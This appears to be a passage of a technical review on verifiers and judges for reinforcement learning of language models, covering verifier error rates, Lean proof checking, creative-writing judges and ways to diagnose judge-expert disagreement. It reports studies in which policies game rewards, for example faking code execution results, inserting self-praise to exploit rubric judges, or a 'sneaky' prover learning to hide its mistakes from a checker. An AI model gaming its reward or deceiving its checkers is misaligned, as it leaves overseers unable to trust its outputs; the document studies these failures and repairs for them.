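Verifier errors don't always lead to reward hacking. If the errors are random, their effect depends on J, the factor that Gupta and Joshi derive, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a J of 0.7. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that J determines the sign of the average training signal and helps determine its size. If J is positive, the policy learns, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

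Even random errors of the same total size can do different amounts of harm. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, a policy's programming score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues report false positives of 10.3% and false negatives of 6.8% for GPT-4o-mini on medical prompts, but these are shares of all judgments. The false positive rate is a share of unmet criteria only, and the false negative rate is a share of met criteria only. If the answers really met 30% of the criteria, the rates would be 10.3 / 70 = 15% and 6.8 / 30 = 23%, so J, which is 1 minus both rates, would be about 0.62. Using the published shares as rates would give 0.83 and make the verifier look much better.

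A more serious problem is that J can change during training. If a checker's only mistake is to accept any answer containing a certain phrase, and 1% of wrong answers contain it at first, J starts at 0.99. Once the policy puts the phrase in every answer, the checker accepts everything and J falls to 0.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always find the true answer. When they rewarded the word "python", accuracy collapsed. The policy wrote something that looked like computer code and then invented the result of running it. When they rewarded the word "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and then did the arithmetic. Its accuracy stopped at about 64%, compared with about 86% under a correct checker.

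The difference depends on whether the feature that the checker rewards tends to appear in better or worse answers. Egashira and colleagues measured whether, before training, answers with a given phrase were better or worse than answers without it. Common phrases associated with worse answers led to collapse, while phrases associated with better answers usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases associated with worse answers tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

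A checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict how much it would harm training. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. Another accepted errors on only one side, so it made fewer mistakes at first, but training with it went worse because it pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate, depending on the side. False negatives, where a checker rejects correct answers, usually did less harm. For example, when a checker rejected every answer in English, one policy learned to answer correctly in Chinese.

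Rubric judges can also have exploitable errors. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) biased a rubric judge by adding a bonus for a known feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting between training steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began sooner when the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones, presumably because ordinary training was already reinforcing the feature. On instruction-following prompts, for example, the policy began exploiting favored words around step 116 but self-praise only around step 478.

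The loss in quality could be large. Training with an unaltered judge raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the judge gave a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, below that of the original model. The exploitation rate also rose under GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that a policy can learn to trigger that model's errors too.

### Repairs

The most direct fix is to use a better verifier. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, the decline in overall quality, as judged by GPT-5.4 without the rubric, shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The change corrected many grading errors, but it couldn't add criteria that the rubric lacked.

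Occasional use of a perfect verifier can also help. Egashira and colleagues used one on one step in ten and the faulty verifier on the rest. This mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step. Using human experts instead of the perfect verifier would be expensive. Each run had up to 500 steps of 256 answers, so experts would have to grade up to 12,800 answers to cover one step in ten and up to 64,000 to cover every second step.

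**Criteria for what to avoid.** *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added a "failure clause" to each group of criteria. The clause names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all credit for the group. Adding a needless high-risk test lowered the score by 5.8 points with these clauses and did not lower it without them. The clauses had only a small effect on training, where the score on the physicians' criteria was 36.8 with them and 34.5 without them, a difference that could be due to variation between runs.

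Yang and colleagues randomly dropped some of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all attempts at a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that GRPO could still compare them. They hoped this would make it harder for the policy to get a high reward by exploiting a single criterion. Suppose one answer is ahead of its group by four points on one criterion, and another is ahead by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of two points, but the first answer's lead is either four or zero, while the second's is usually between one and three. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal for broad improvement than for an exploit that satisfies one criterion.

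They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on separate test prompts. These are its scores for an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

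Dropout mainly slowed the later decline. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have worked better than continuing to step 600 with dropout, though finding the peak requires the more expensive judge. Dropping similar criteria together helped further, because otherwise a near-copy of a missing criterion can keep rewarding the same trick. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the policy's attempts made the late medical score worse (27.0). Because Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded with rubrics, these results can't show whether dropout prevents the kind of decline that only rubric-free judges detected.

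Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward's accuracy matters most among the best answers, because training moves the policy toward them. A criterion that separates terrible answers from mediocre ones becomes useless once the policy stops producing terrible answers. They therefore derived criteria by comparing excellent answers with very good ones, including some from stronger models, and found that this substantially reduced overoptimization.

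Human preferences can also guide the choice of criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* trained a model to write rubrics that ranked reports the way people had. These rubrics predicted preferences in new comparisons better than general rubrics written by people or query-specific ones written by GPT-5. Like any other fixed rubric, they could still fail once a policy trains on them.

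A developer could update the rubric during training by adding criteria as new faults appear, such as a penalty for burying urgent advice once the model starts doing it. Mahmoud and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. Updating the rubric is the most direct answer to Sadler's point that some criteria become relevant only after a grader has seen the work, but someone has to notice each new fault first.

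Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a way to tell when to stop training without using stronger judges. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose as the policy learned the rubric's criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, it stopped rising midway through training, within 100 steps of when the reference models' scores peaked.

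But the reference models also used the rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B, both signals kept improving almost to the end of training, yet judges without the rubric still preferred the original model. Stopping early also helps only if quality improves at first. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

In these studies, only Goel and colleagues had human experts judge the trained policy. Mahmoud and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* all used models as judges, so the evidence that a repair works is usually that another model rated the result better.

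## Mathematical proof and creative writing

In formal mathematics, a program can check a proof with near certainty, so a developer doesn't have to ask another model whether an answer is right. Creative writing has no such program, and human verdicts on it depend heavily on who is reading.

### What Lean certifies

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, which someone first has to translate from the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call Lean's kernel, which does the checking, a trust boundary because its guarantee covers neither the translation before the check nor the scoring after it.

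A small translation error can make a true theorem false. One problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 Lean problems, compares two sets of numbers:

$$M = \{a^2+1\}, \qquad N = \{b^2-4b+5\}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ can be any positive whole numbers. Because $b^2-4b+5 = (b-2)^2+1$, the set $N$ contains 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on. $M$ contains the same numbers except 1, so $M$ lies inside $N$, which is what the theorem states. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, which can't be negative, and Lean replaces any negative difference between them with 0. For $b$ = 1, it calculates 1 − 4 = 0 and adds 5, which gives 5 instead of 2. Under this arithmetic $N$ contains only 5, 10, 17 and so on, while $M$ still contains 2. The Lean version of the theorem is therefore false, so no policy could earn a reward for proving it.

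Other errors make a theorem far too easy. One problem in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is $N$ letters. An early Lean version expressed "shortest" by requiring that no number smaller than $N$ be a period. That includes 0, which counts as a period of every word because shifting a word by 0 letters leaves it unchanged, so no word can meet the condition. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a policy could prove the theorem without reasoning about words, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

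Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem by Paul Erdős whose Lean statement was mistakenly weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A surprisingly easy proof can therefore be a useful warning that the formal statement may be wrong, if someone reads the proof.

### An audit of five benchmarks

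To look for such mistakes, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for common hazards, such as subtraction that could fall below zero. They ran the programs on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and got 4,833 findings. A program could prove that something was wrong in 398 of these, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem.

Neither number is an error rate, because several versions contain the same problems, one problem can trigger several warnings, and many warnings are false alarms. ProverBench alone, with 325 problems, accounts for 208 of the 398 proven faults, mostly because it stored statements as axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover could "prove" such a statement by citing it.

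Faulty statements can raise or lower a model's score. The researchers corrected 20 problems with proven faults and tested two small provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original problems, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. The researchers also compared ProofNet, a set of 371 textbook problems, with a version in which people had strengthened statements that were too weak. The provers scored lower on the strengthened version. As with test suites, the two kinds of error can partly cancel out in an average score.

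The software around the kernel can fail too. Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug that sometimes made it report no error for a theorem the kernel had never checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug.

Models can help review translations, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so experts would have to read about four warnings to find one real error. It was much better at noticing missing conditions than subtle changes in meaning.

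Lean can still be useful as a reward when the translation is imperfect. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that needs no answer key. It takes the policy's most common answer to a problem, translates it into Lean and accepts it only if a prover can prove it. About 15% of the answers accepted this way were wrong, probably mostly because of bad translations. Yet a policy trained with this reward averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for one trained with the correct answers.

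### What experts decided in autumn 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer could check. People had to check the other roughly 400 by reading them. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean is very good at catching.

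Even for the papers with code, mathematicians had to decide whether the formal statement matched the problem, whether the paper explained the idea, how much the result mattered and who deserved credit. Lean accepts any valid proof, whether of a textbook exercise or a famous theorem, so a reward based on it alone would not favor important results over trivial ones.

Credit became an issue later that month, when OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The result is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills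 Theory* (2026) that the committee also objected to OpenAI's failure to properly credit the earlier human work behind it. The two verdicts don't conflict, because a proof can be correct and badly attributed. A developer who wants proofs to be both correct and properly credited needs a separate standard for attribution, which experts in the field would have to supply.

Another result from November did contradict expert opinion. Multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices by the school method takes about $n^3$ arithmetic operations. Over decades, researchers had lowered that exponent to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI's model proved that it is exactly 9/4, as Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 9/4 means a billion operations,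 while an exponent of 2 would mean a hundred million.

The proof rightly overrides the experts' expectation here. That expectation was a forecast about an open problem, and they could get no feedback on it until someone settled the question. By Kahneman and Klein's standards, such a forecast deserves little trust. Lean has checked the exponent, so a mathematician who still believed it was 2 would have to show that its formal definition was wrong, which is still a matter for expert judgment.

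### Solutions that people can follow

A correct proof can still be very hard to understand. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem with grade-school mathematics. When they trained a model only to get correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check in limited time.

They then trained a small model as a verifier and a larger model as both a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced it. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, which suggests that writing for a weaker checker can also make work clearer for people. But they became less accurate at judging the sneaky ones, so the same method can also teach a model to hide its mistakes.

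Readers no longer need to follow every step of a proof to know that a result is true if Lean has checked it. But a reader who wants to use the idea elsewhere still needs an explanation, and a reward based on Lean's check is the same for a clear proof as for an impenetrable one. Outside researchers have re-proved OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices, giving other mathematicians a second way to understand it. A developer who wanted the model itself to explain its results well would need to reward good prose.

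### Model judges and research papers

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could provide such a reward. They removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from selected high-quality computer science papers. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote replacements of similar length. The same two models then compared each replacement with the original and preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

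Rubrics made the result more extreme. When GPT-5.6 wrote instructions for generating a rubric for each paper, the model's section scored higher than the human one every time. The rubrics tended to list the paper's claims, methods and results, so they favored a section that covered all of these. A human author lost points for leaving the detailed results out of the introduction and saving them for a later section. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar preference for coverage in medical rubrics.

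Li and colleagues treat this as a failure to recognize expert writing, which assumes the human sections were better. That is plausible for carefully chosen papers, but no readers compared the human sections with the models' to confirm it. The human sections' writers were experts in computer science, but not necessarily in prose.

To correct the rubrics, the researchers assumed that the human sections should score higher. One model generated rubrics from a set of instructions and used them to score human and model sections. A second model reviewed the cases where the human section scored lower and revised the instructions. After several rounds, the average score gap on five papers kept out of this process went from 4.2 points in favor of the model sections to 2.76 points in favor of the human sections. The new rubrics gave more credit for choosing what to include and for keeping to the purpose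 of the section.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement reflects quality. The second model had to find criteria that favor the human text, and it could do that by using features that merely identify human authors. Li and colleagues told it to avoid superficial clues, but it may not have done so. VARL's discriminator has the same weakness.

The results of training are more encouraging, though preliminary. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, with the new rubrics and compared its sections with the original model's in a blind test on their own papers. They preferred the trained model 16 times and the original twice. In a similar test on continuations of published stories, they preferred the trained model 19 to 1. The researchers were the only judges, and both tests compared two models, so neither measured whether the trained model had caught up with human writers.

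### Judges of creative writing

Two larger datasets measure how well models predict people's preferences in creative writing. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of stories that people posted on a Reddit forum in response to writing prompts, using upvotes to determine which story readers preferred. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, for which trained annotators scored poems, scripts, advertisements and other texts written by 20 language models.

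| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Reddit users | Language models |
| Whose preferences | Reddit users | 11 trained annotators |
| Pairs in the test | 2,480 | 1,800 (1,200 English, 600 Chinese) |
| Accuracy of general-purpose model judges | About 56% to 73% | 42% to 69%, average 53.9% |
| Best reward model | 78% | 81.8% in English, 73.3% in Chinese |

The best off-the-shelf judge in LitBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was clearly more accurate than guessing, which would give 50%. Models trained on 43,827 other pairs of Reddit stories were more accurate still. Asking one kind of trained model to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

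Upvotes are a rough measure of quality, partly because an early story has more time to collect them. Fein and colleagues therefore used only pairs in which the more popular story had been posted later. Longer stories also tended to win, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. Both steps mattered when they trained a small reward model. Its accuracy on the test leveled off at 65% when pairs were chosen without regard to posting time, and at 70% when only the length correction was left out. In the second case, the model usually scored the longer story higher. The researchers also read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a surprising joke.

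They also checked whether the results carried over to stories written by models. A trained reward model ranked 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the stories it ranked best and worst, generally agreeing with its ranking. Like the Reddit voters, the workers were ordinary readers, and telling the best of 64 stories from the worst is much easier than ranking several similar attempts during training.

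WritingPreferenceBench came closer to an expert standard. Its annotators had passed a test in critiquing creative texts and received eight hours of training, though they didn't have to be published writers or editors. Ying and colleagues first removed texts with serious errors in grammar, facts or following the prompt. Three annotators then rated each remaining text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the dataset only if at least two of them agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

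General-purpose judges did little better than guessing on these pairs. Ying and colleagues conclude that models mostly detect objective errors and struggle when there are none. But the pairs may not be as closely matched as the researchers intended. In English, the lengths of the winning texts varied about three times as much as those of the losing texts, which would be impossible if the two texts in every pair were nearly equal in length.

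Their other main conclusion, that reward models do much better when they reason first, also needs qualification. The 81.8% comes from one model in English. The three models that reason first averaged about 65% across both languages. Four reward models that gave a score without reasoning averaged 52.7%, but two of them have identical English results in seven of eight genres, probably because of a copying error.

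Scores also varied between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80.0% of English poetry pairs but only 34.8% of script pairs. The percentages imply 25 poetry pairs and 23 script pairs, so chance could explain much of the difference. Still, 13 of the 14 judges chose the annotators' preferred script less than half the time. If that pattern held in a larger sample, it would be a shared bias, which averaging the judges' verdicts can't remove.

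Newer models have not solved the problem. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a sample of the same pairs, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Their average accuracy was 57.7% without a rubric and 57.8% with one. When the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict in 78.7% of pairs and GPT-5.2 in 46.0%, which means that they often chose by position rather than content. Kimi K2.6 changed its verdict in 10.6% of pairs but was right only 55.9% of the time.

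These models are no longer the strongest available, and a better judge may help. When Li and colleagues applied their new rubrics to stories, Qwen3.5-27B still scored model writing above the human originals, while three more capable judges scored the originals higher. But training against a strong judge has its own risks. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning judges learned to fool the separate "gold" judge that stood in for true quality. The policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that is also scored by a model.

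### Expert readers and ordinary readers

Models' higher scores on LitBench don't show that they predict ordinary readers' taste better than trained readers' taste, because the two datasets differ in too many other ways. LitBench compares stories by people. The other dataset compares texts by models and, unlike LitBench, leaves out texts with obvious faults. The trained reward models in LitBench had also learned from the same kind of votes they were later tested on.

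*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* compares experts and lay readers more directly, because both groups judged the same kinds of passages. When AI models imitated well-known authors using only instructions and examples in the prompt, experts strongly preferred the passages by human writers, while lay readers had mixed preferences. Fine-tuning the models on an author's books reversed the experts' preference and also moved lay readers toward the AI passages. Experts and lay readers can therefore disagree about the same text, but better writing can sometimes appeal to both.

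Suppose, in an invented example, that 70% of ordinary readers prefer story A to story B, while 80% of editors prefer B. A developer collects votes from a group that is 90% ordinary readers and 10% editors. Story A then gets

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.65$$

or 65% of the votes. A reward model trained on these votes learns to favor A, and the editors' disagreement looks like random noise. Recruiting more people in the same proportions only makes the result more certain. If editors made up more than 40% of the group, B would win, although nobody's taste had changed. "What people prefer" therefore has no single answer here until the developer decides which people count.

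Even with a better way of learning from preferences, someone still has to choose whose preferences to use. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained two models in turn, one to write a rubric for each prompt and the other to use it to choose between two responses. Both earned a reward when the choice matched the preference in the data. This raised accuracy on standard tests of reward models by an average of 4.7% over earlier methods. But the rubrics would come to describe what the people supplying the preferences like, whether the data were Reddit votes or editors' verdicts.

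Experts don't automatically deserve the final say. A model that writes bedtime stories or jokes for the general public should probably please its readers, even if an editor finds the results predictable, but a novelist who wants help with a manuscript may care much more about the editor's view. Ordinary readers may also tire of the jokes and twists that win votes on Reddit by the twentieth story from the same model, and a single comparison between two stories can't measure that.

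Experts are not a single group either. Fein and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Amabile in which expert writers largely agreed when they ranked poetry and prose, but the English teachers in Diederich's study often disagreed about the same texts. A developer could train separate reward models for different audiences and let the user choose between them, or tell one model whose taste to follow. Either way, the developer would need to record who gave each verdict, because that information is lost when votes are pooled.

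## Finding the cause of a disagreement

When an editor rejects a story that a reward model scores highly, the two may have different readers in mind. But the reward model may also have misread the story, or the editor may have been tired. The developer needs to know which, because each cause calls for a different response:

| Cause | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier misapplies a criterion | Regrade with a stronger verifier | Repair the verifier |
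| The criteria omit something or weight it badly | Compare verdicts with and without the rubric | Rewrite the criteria |
| The expert's verdict is noise | Have a second expert judge blind, with known good work mixed in | Average more experts |
| The expert responds to something irrelevant, such as length or polish | Keep the content the same and vary the length or polish | Correct the experts |
| The verifier and the expert judge different goals | Follow later outcomes | Decide openly between the goals |

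Running all five tests on every task would be expensive. Medical schools have a cheap way to find the tasks that most need them.

### A method from medical examinations

Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, used examinations in which each candidate received both a checklist score and an overall grade. The grade was a clear fail, borderline or one of three levels of pass, and they counted borderline as not passing. These are the results for 230 candidates at one station:

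| | Passed on overall grade | Did not pass on overall grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed checklist** | 166 | 26 | 192 |
| **Failed checklist** | 9 | 29 | 38 |
| **Total** | 175 | 55 | 230 |

The two results agree for 195 candidates, or 85%. Of the other 35, 26 passed only the checklist and 9 passed only on the overall grade. If neither score were more lenient than the other, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that. With $b$ disagreements in one direction and $c$ in the other, the statistic is

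$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(26-9)^2}{26+9} = 8.3$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. But the formula ignores the candidates on whom the scores agree, so 35 disagreements would give the same result among 10,000 candidates as among 230. Pell and colleagues therefore divided by the number of disagreements they considered tolerable, which they set at 10% of the $N$ candidates:

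$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{0.1N} = \frac{(26-9)^2}{0.1 \times 230} = 12.6$$

They recommend investigating any station that reaches 4. Over four years at their medical school, 15 to 20% of stations had a substantial disparity between the two scores, a lopsided split among borderline candidates, or both.

The direction of a disagreement can suggest its cause. When many candidates pass on the checklist but fail on the examiners' overall grade, the examiners may have noticed a problem the checklist leaves out, such as unsafe practice. At one station, 25 candidates passed only on the overall grade and 8 only on the checklist, probably because examiners were rewarding something not on the checklist.

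In both formulas, disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. If 35 candidates passed only on the checklist and another 35 passed only on the overall grade, the scores would disagree on 70 people, but both formulas would give zero. In the real data, one station's 35 disagreements split 23 to 12 and partly cancelled out, so its result on the second measure was only 4.5. A developer who uses this method should therefore also report overall agreement.

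The warning level also depends on sample size. The same percentages among 2,300 outputs would give 126 instead of 12.6, so a developer with thousands of outputs would get warnings about trivial imbalances. The imbalance as a share of all outputs, here 17 / 230 = 7.4%, doesn't increase with sample size.

The treatment of borderline grades matters even more. All 26 candidates who passed only the checklist had borderline grades. Excluding the 48 borderline candidates therefore reverses the imbalance, because 9 candidates still passed only on the overall grade. A lopsided table is a good reason to investigate a task, but it doesn't identify the cause of the disagreement.

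Sometimes the only cause is a difference in strictness. The medical school limited this by using the overall grades to set the checklist's pass mark. Model judges can differ widely in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 model judges scored 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points.

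A judge's consistent strictness does no harm under GRPO, but it matters whenever a developer uses a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays were passed by people but failed by one judge. Using 100 human-scored essays to correct the judge's average reduced this to 10%, although another 16% now passed when they should have failed. A developer should make this adjustment before looking for other causes.

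### Testing the verifier

A verifier can misapply even an explicit criterion. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a question about a child who refuses to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override the refusal, but GPT-4o-mini gave credit to a response that argued overriding it could be justified. If a stronger verifier reads the same answer and rubric and sides with the expert, the first verifier was probably at fault. Running the same verifier again is a poor substitute, because Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores from one judge made them more stable but not accurate.

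The stronger verifier should come from a different model family than the policy, because models tend to favor their own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests to check the judgments. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, at 97%, so high overall accuracy doesn't rule out this bias.

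One possible explanation is that a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty groups. The bias varied widely between models, and some showed none. On HealthBench, where a panel of models had to supply the correct verdicts, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100. In a separate test on following instructions, a panel of five judges reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Self-preference is a concern for designs like Goel and colleagues', which used a frozen copy of the policy as its grader.

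Verifiers can also show a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores on separate criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces research on this effect in human ratings to Thorndike in 1920. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria after accounting for essay quality. Asking about each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16. But Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time than when they saw the whole list, so reducing one bias may worsen another.

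### Testing the criteria

If a reliable verifier applies the rubric correctly and the expert still disagrees, the rubric may be the problem. The rubric-free comparison that Mahmoud and colleagues used can test this. If judges side with the expert only when they can't see the rubric, the rubric probably omits something or gives something the wrong weight.

A judge without a rubric can also be wrong. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) found that models were better at telling physicians' answers from bad ones with a rubric for the specific question than with no rubric. That test probably favored rubrics, because a model had written the bad answers to satisfy criteria from unrelated questions.

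Experts' comments can reveal differences that rubric scores miss. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), teachers used a rubric to rate teaching materials from several AI systems. The ratings were inconclusive, but in written comments the teachers described clear differences in creativity and usefulness. A model judge that used rubrics also found only small differences.

A developer can test the weights by recalculating the scores from the existing verdicts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *JudgmentBench* with rubric scores for legal answers written at three levels of quality. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, better answers earned more points but also lost more to deductions. Removing the deductions made the model's ranking much more accurate but hardly changed the ranking from attorneys' scores, so the deductions were not the main problem there. Better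 and worse answers had tied on about three-quarters of the criteria, which suggests that most criteria did not measure what separated them.

Sadler's test for a sufficient list, which looks for work that meets every criterion but isn't good, can also be used to improve a rubric. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model write an answer that meets every criterion. A second model, which sees only the task and the answer, lists what a good answer would still need, and the omissions become new criteria. They do the same with deliberately bad answers to find faults that the rubric doesn't penalize. The reviewers are models and may overlook what an expert would notice, so it would be better to have experts review at least some of the answers.

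Clarifying a rubric's wording is not enough to make model judges agree with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) rewrote the criteria on which model judges disagreed most, and the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. A developer should therefore check a revised rubric against new expert verdicts rather than rely on agreement among the judges.

### Testing the experts

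A second expert should judge the disputed outputs without knowing either verdict or who wrote them. Hiding authorship matters for model judges too, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that authorship labels could bias them in either direction. The disputed outputs should be mixed with good human work, such as METR's merged patches, to measure how strict the expert is.

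The sample that a second expert reviews should include outputs on which the verifier and the first expert agreed, as well as those on which they disagreed. Suppose the second expert reverses the first on 30% of the disputed outputs. If the second expert also reverses the first on 25% of the undisputed outputs, most of the 30% is probably ordinary noise, and the developer should average the judgments of more experts.

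Developers can have people create work of known quality. In *PPT-Eval*, Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) had people create files for 30 PowerPoint tasks, with results that ranged from no progress to perfect. They used the files to test their rubrics, but a developer could use similar files to test experts.

If several experts agree with one another but not with the verifier, they may share a bias. Yang and colleagues tested this in their legal study, in which attorneys had ranked answers much more accurately by comparing pairs than by using rubrics. The better answer had almost always been the longer one, so the researchers left it unchanged and had a model rewrite the weaker answer to roughly reverse the difference in length. In 300 repeated comparisons, the attorneys' preference for the better answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

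If being longer helps an answer by $L$ percentage points and being shorter hurts it equally, and $Q$ is the advantage from everything else, then

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad\qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

This gives $L$ = 13.3 and $Q$ = 7.0, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage, and the study is weaker evidence for comparative judgment than its ranking results suggest. But the rewriting did not hold content fixed, since a longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis. Isolating the effect of length would require adding words without adding substance.

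Research on student essays has the same difficulty. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, found that length explained another 24% of the variation in trained raters' scores after accounting for students' English proficiency and other characteristics. They then gave 84 trainee teachers short, medium and long essays that the trained raters had scored equally. The trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11 and the long ones 2.70. Either the trainees undervalued length or the trained raters overvalued it. Fleckenstein and colleagues favor the first explanation, but the experiment can't show which is right because the trained raters' scores were its only measure of quality.

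Other preference data are consistent with a bias toward length. *BA-DPO* (2026) analyzed a dataset in which people who preferred one of two answers chose the longer one 73% of the time when it was at least 1.5 times as long. However, the longer answers may have been better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) offers clearer evidence about model judges. When people rated two answers as equal but a model picked one, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

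Applying a length penalty to expert judgments can overcorrect them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which two such penalties more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer. Having experts compare answers of similar length is safer because it reduces the influence of length without assuming that shorter is better.

### Following later outcomes

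Some disagreements remain after all these tests because both verdicts are right about different things. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinical answers that did better in pairwise comparisons tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. The preferred answers were also longer, so a bias toward length may explain part of this. But someone could also reasonably prefer an answer for its clarity or thoroughness and miss a danger in it.

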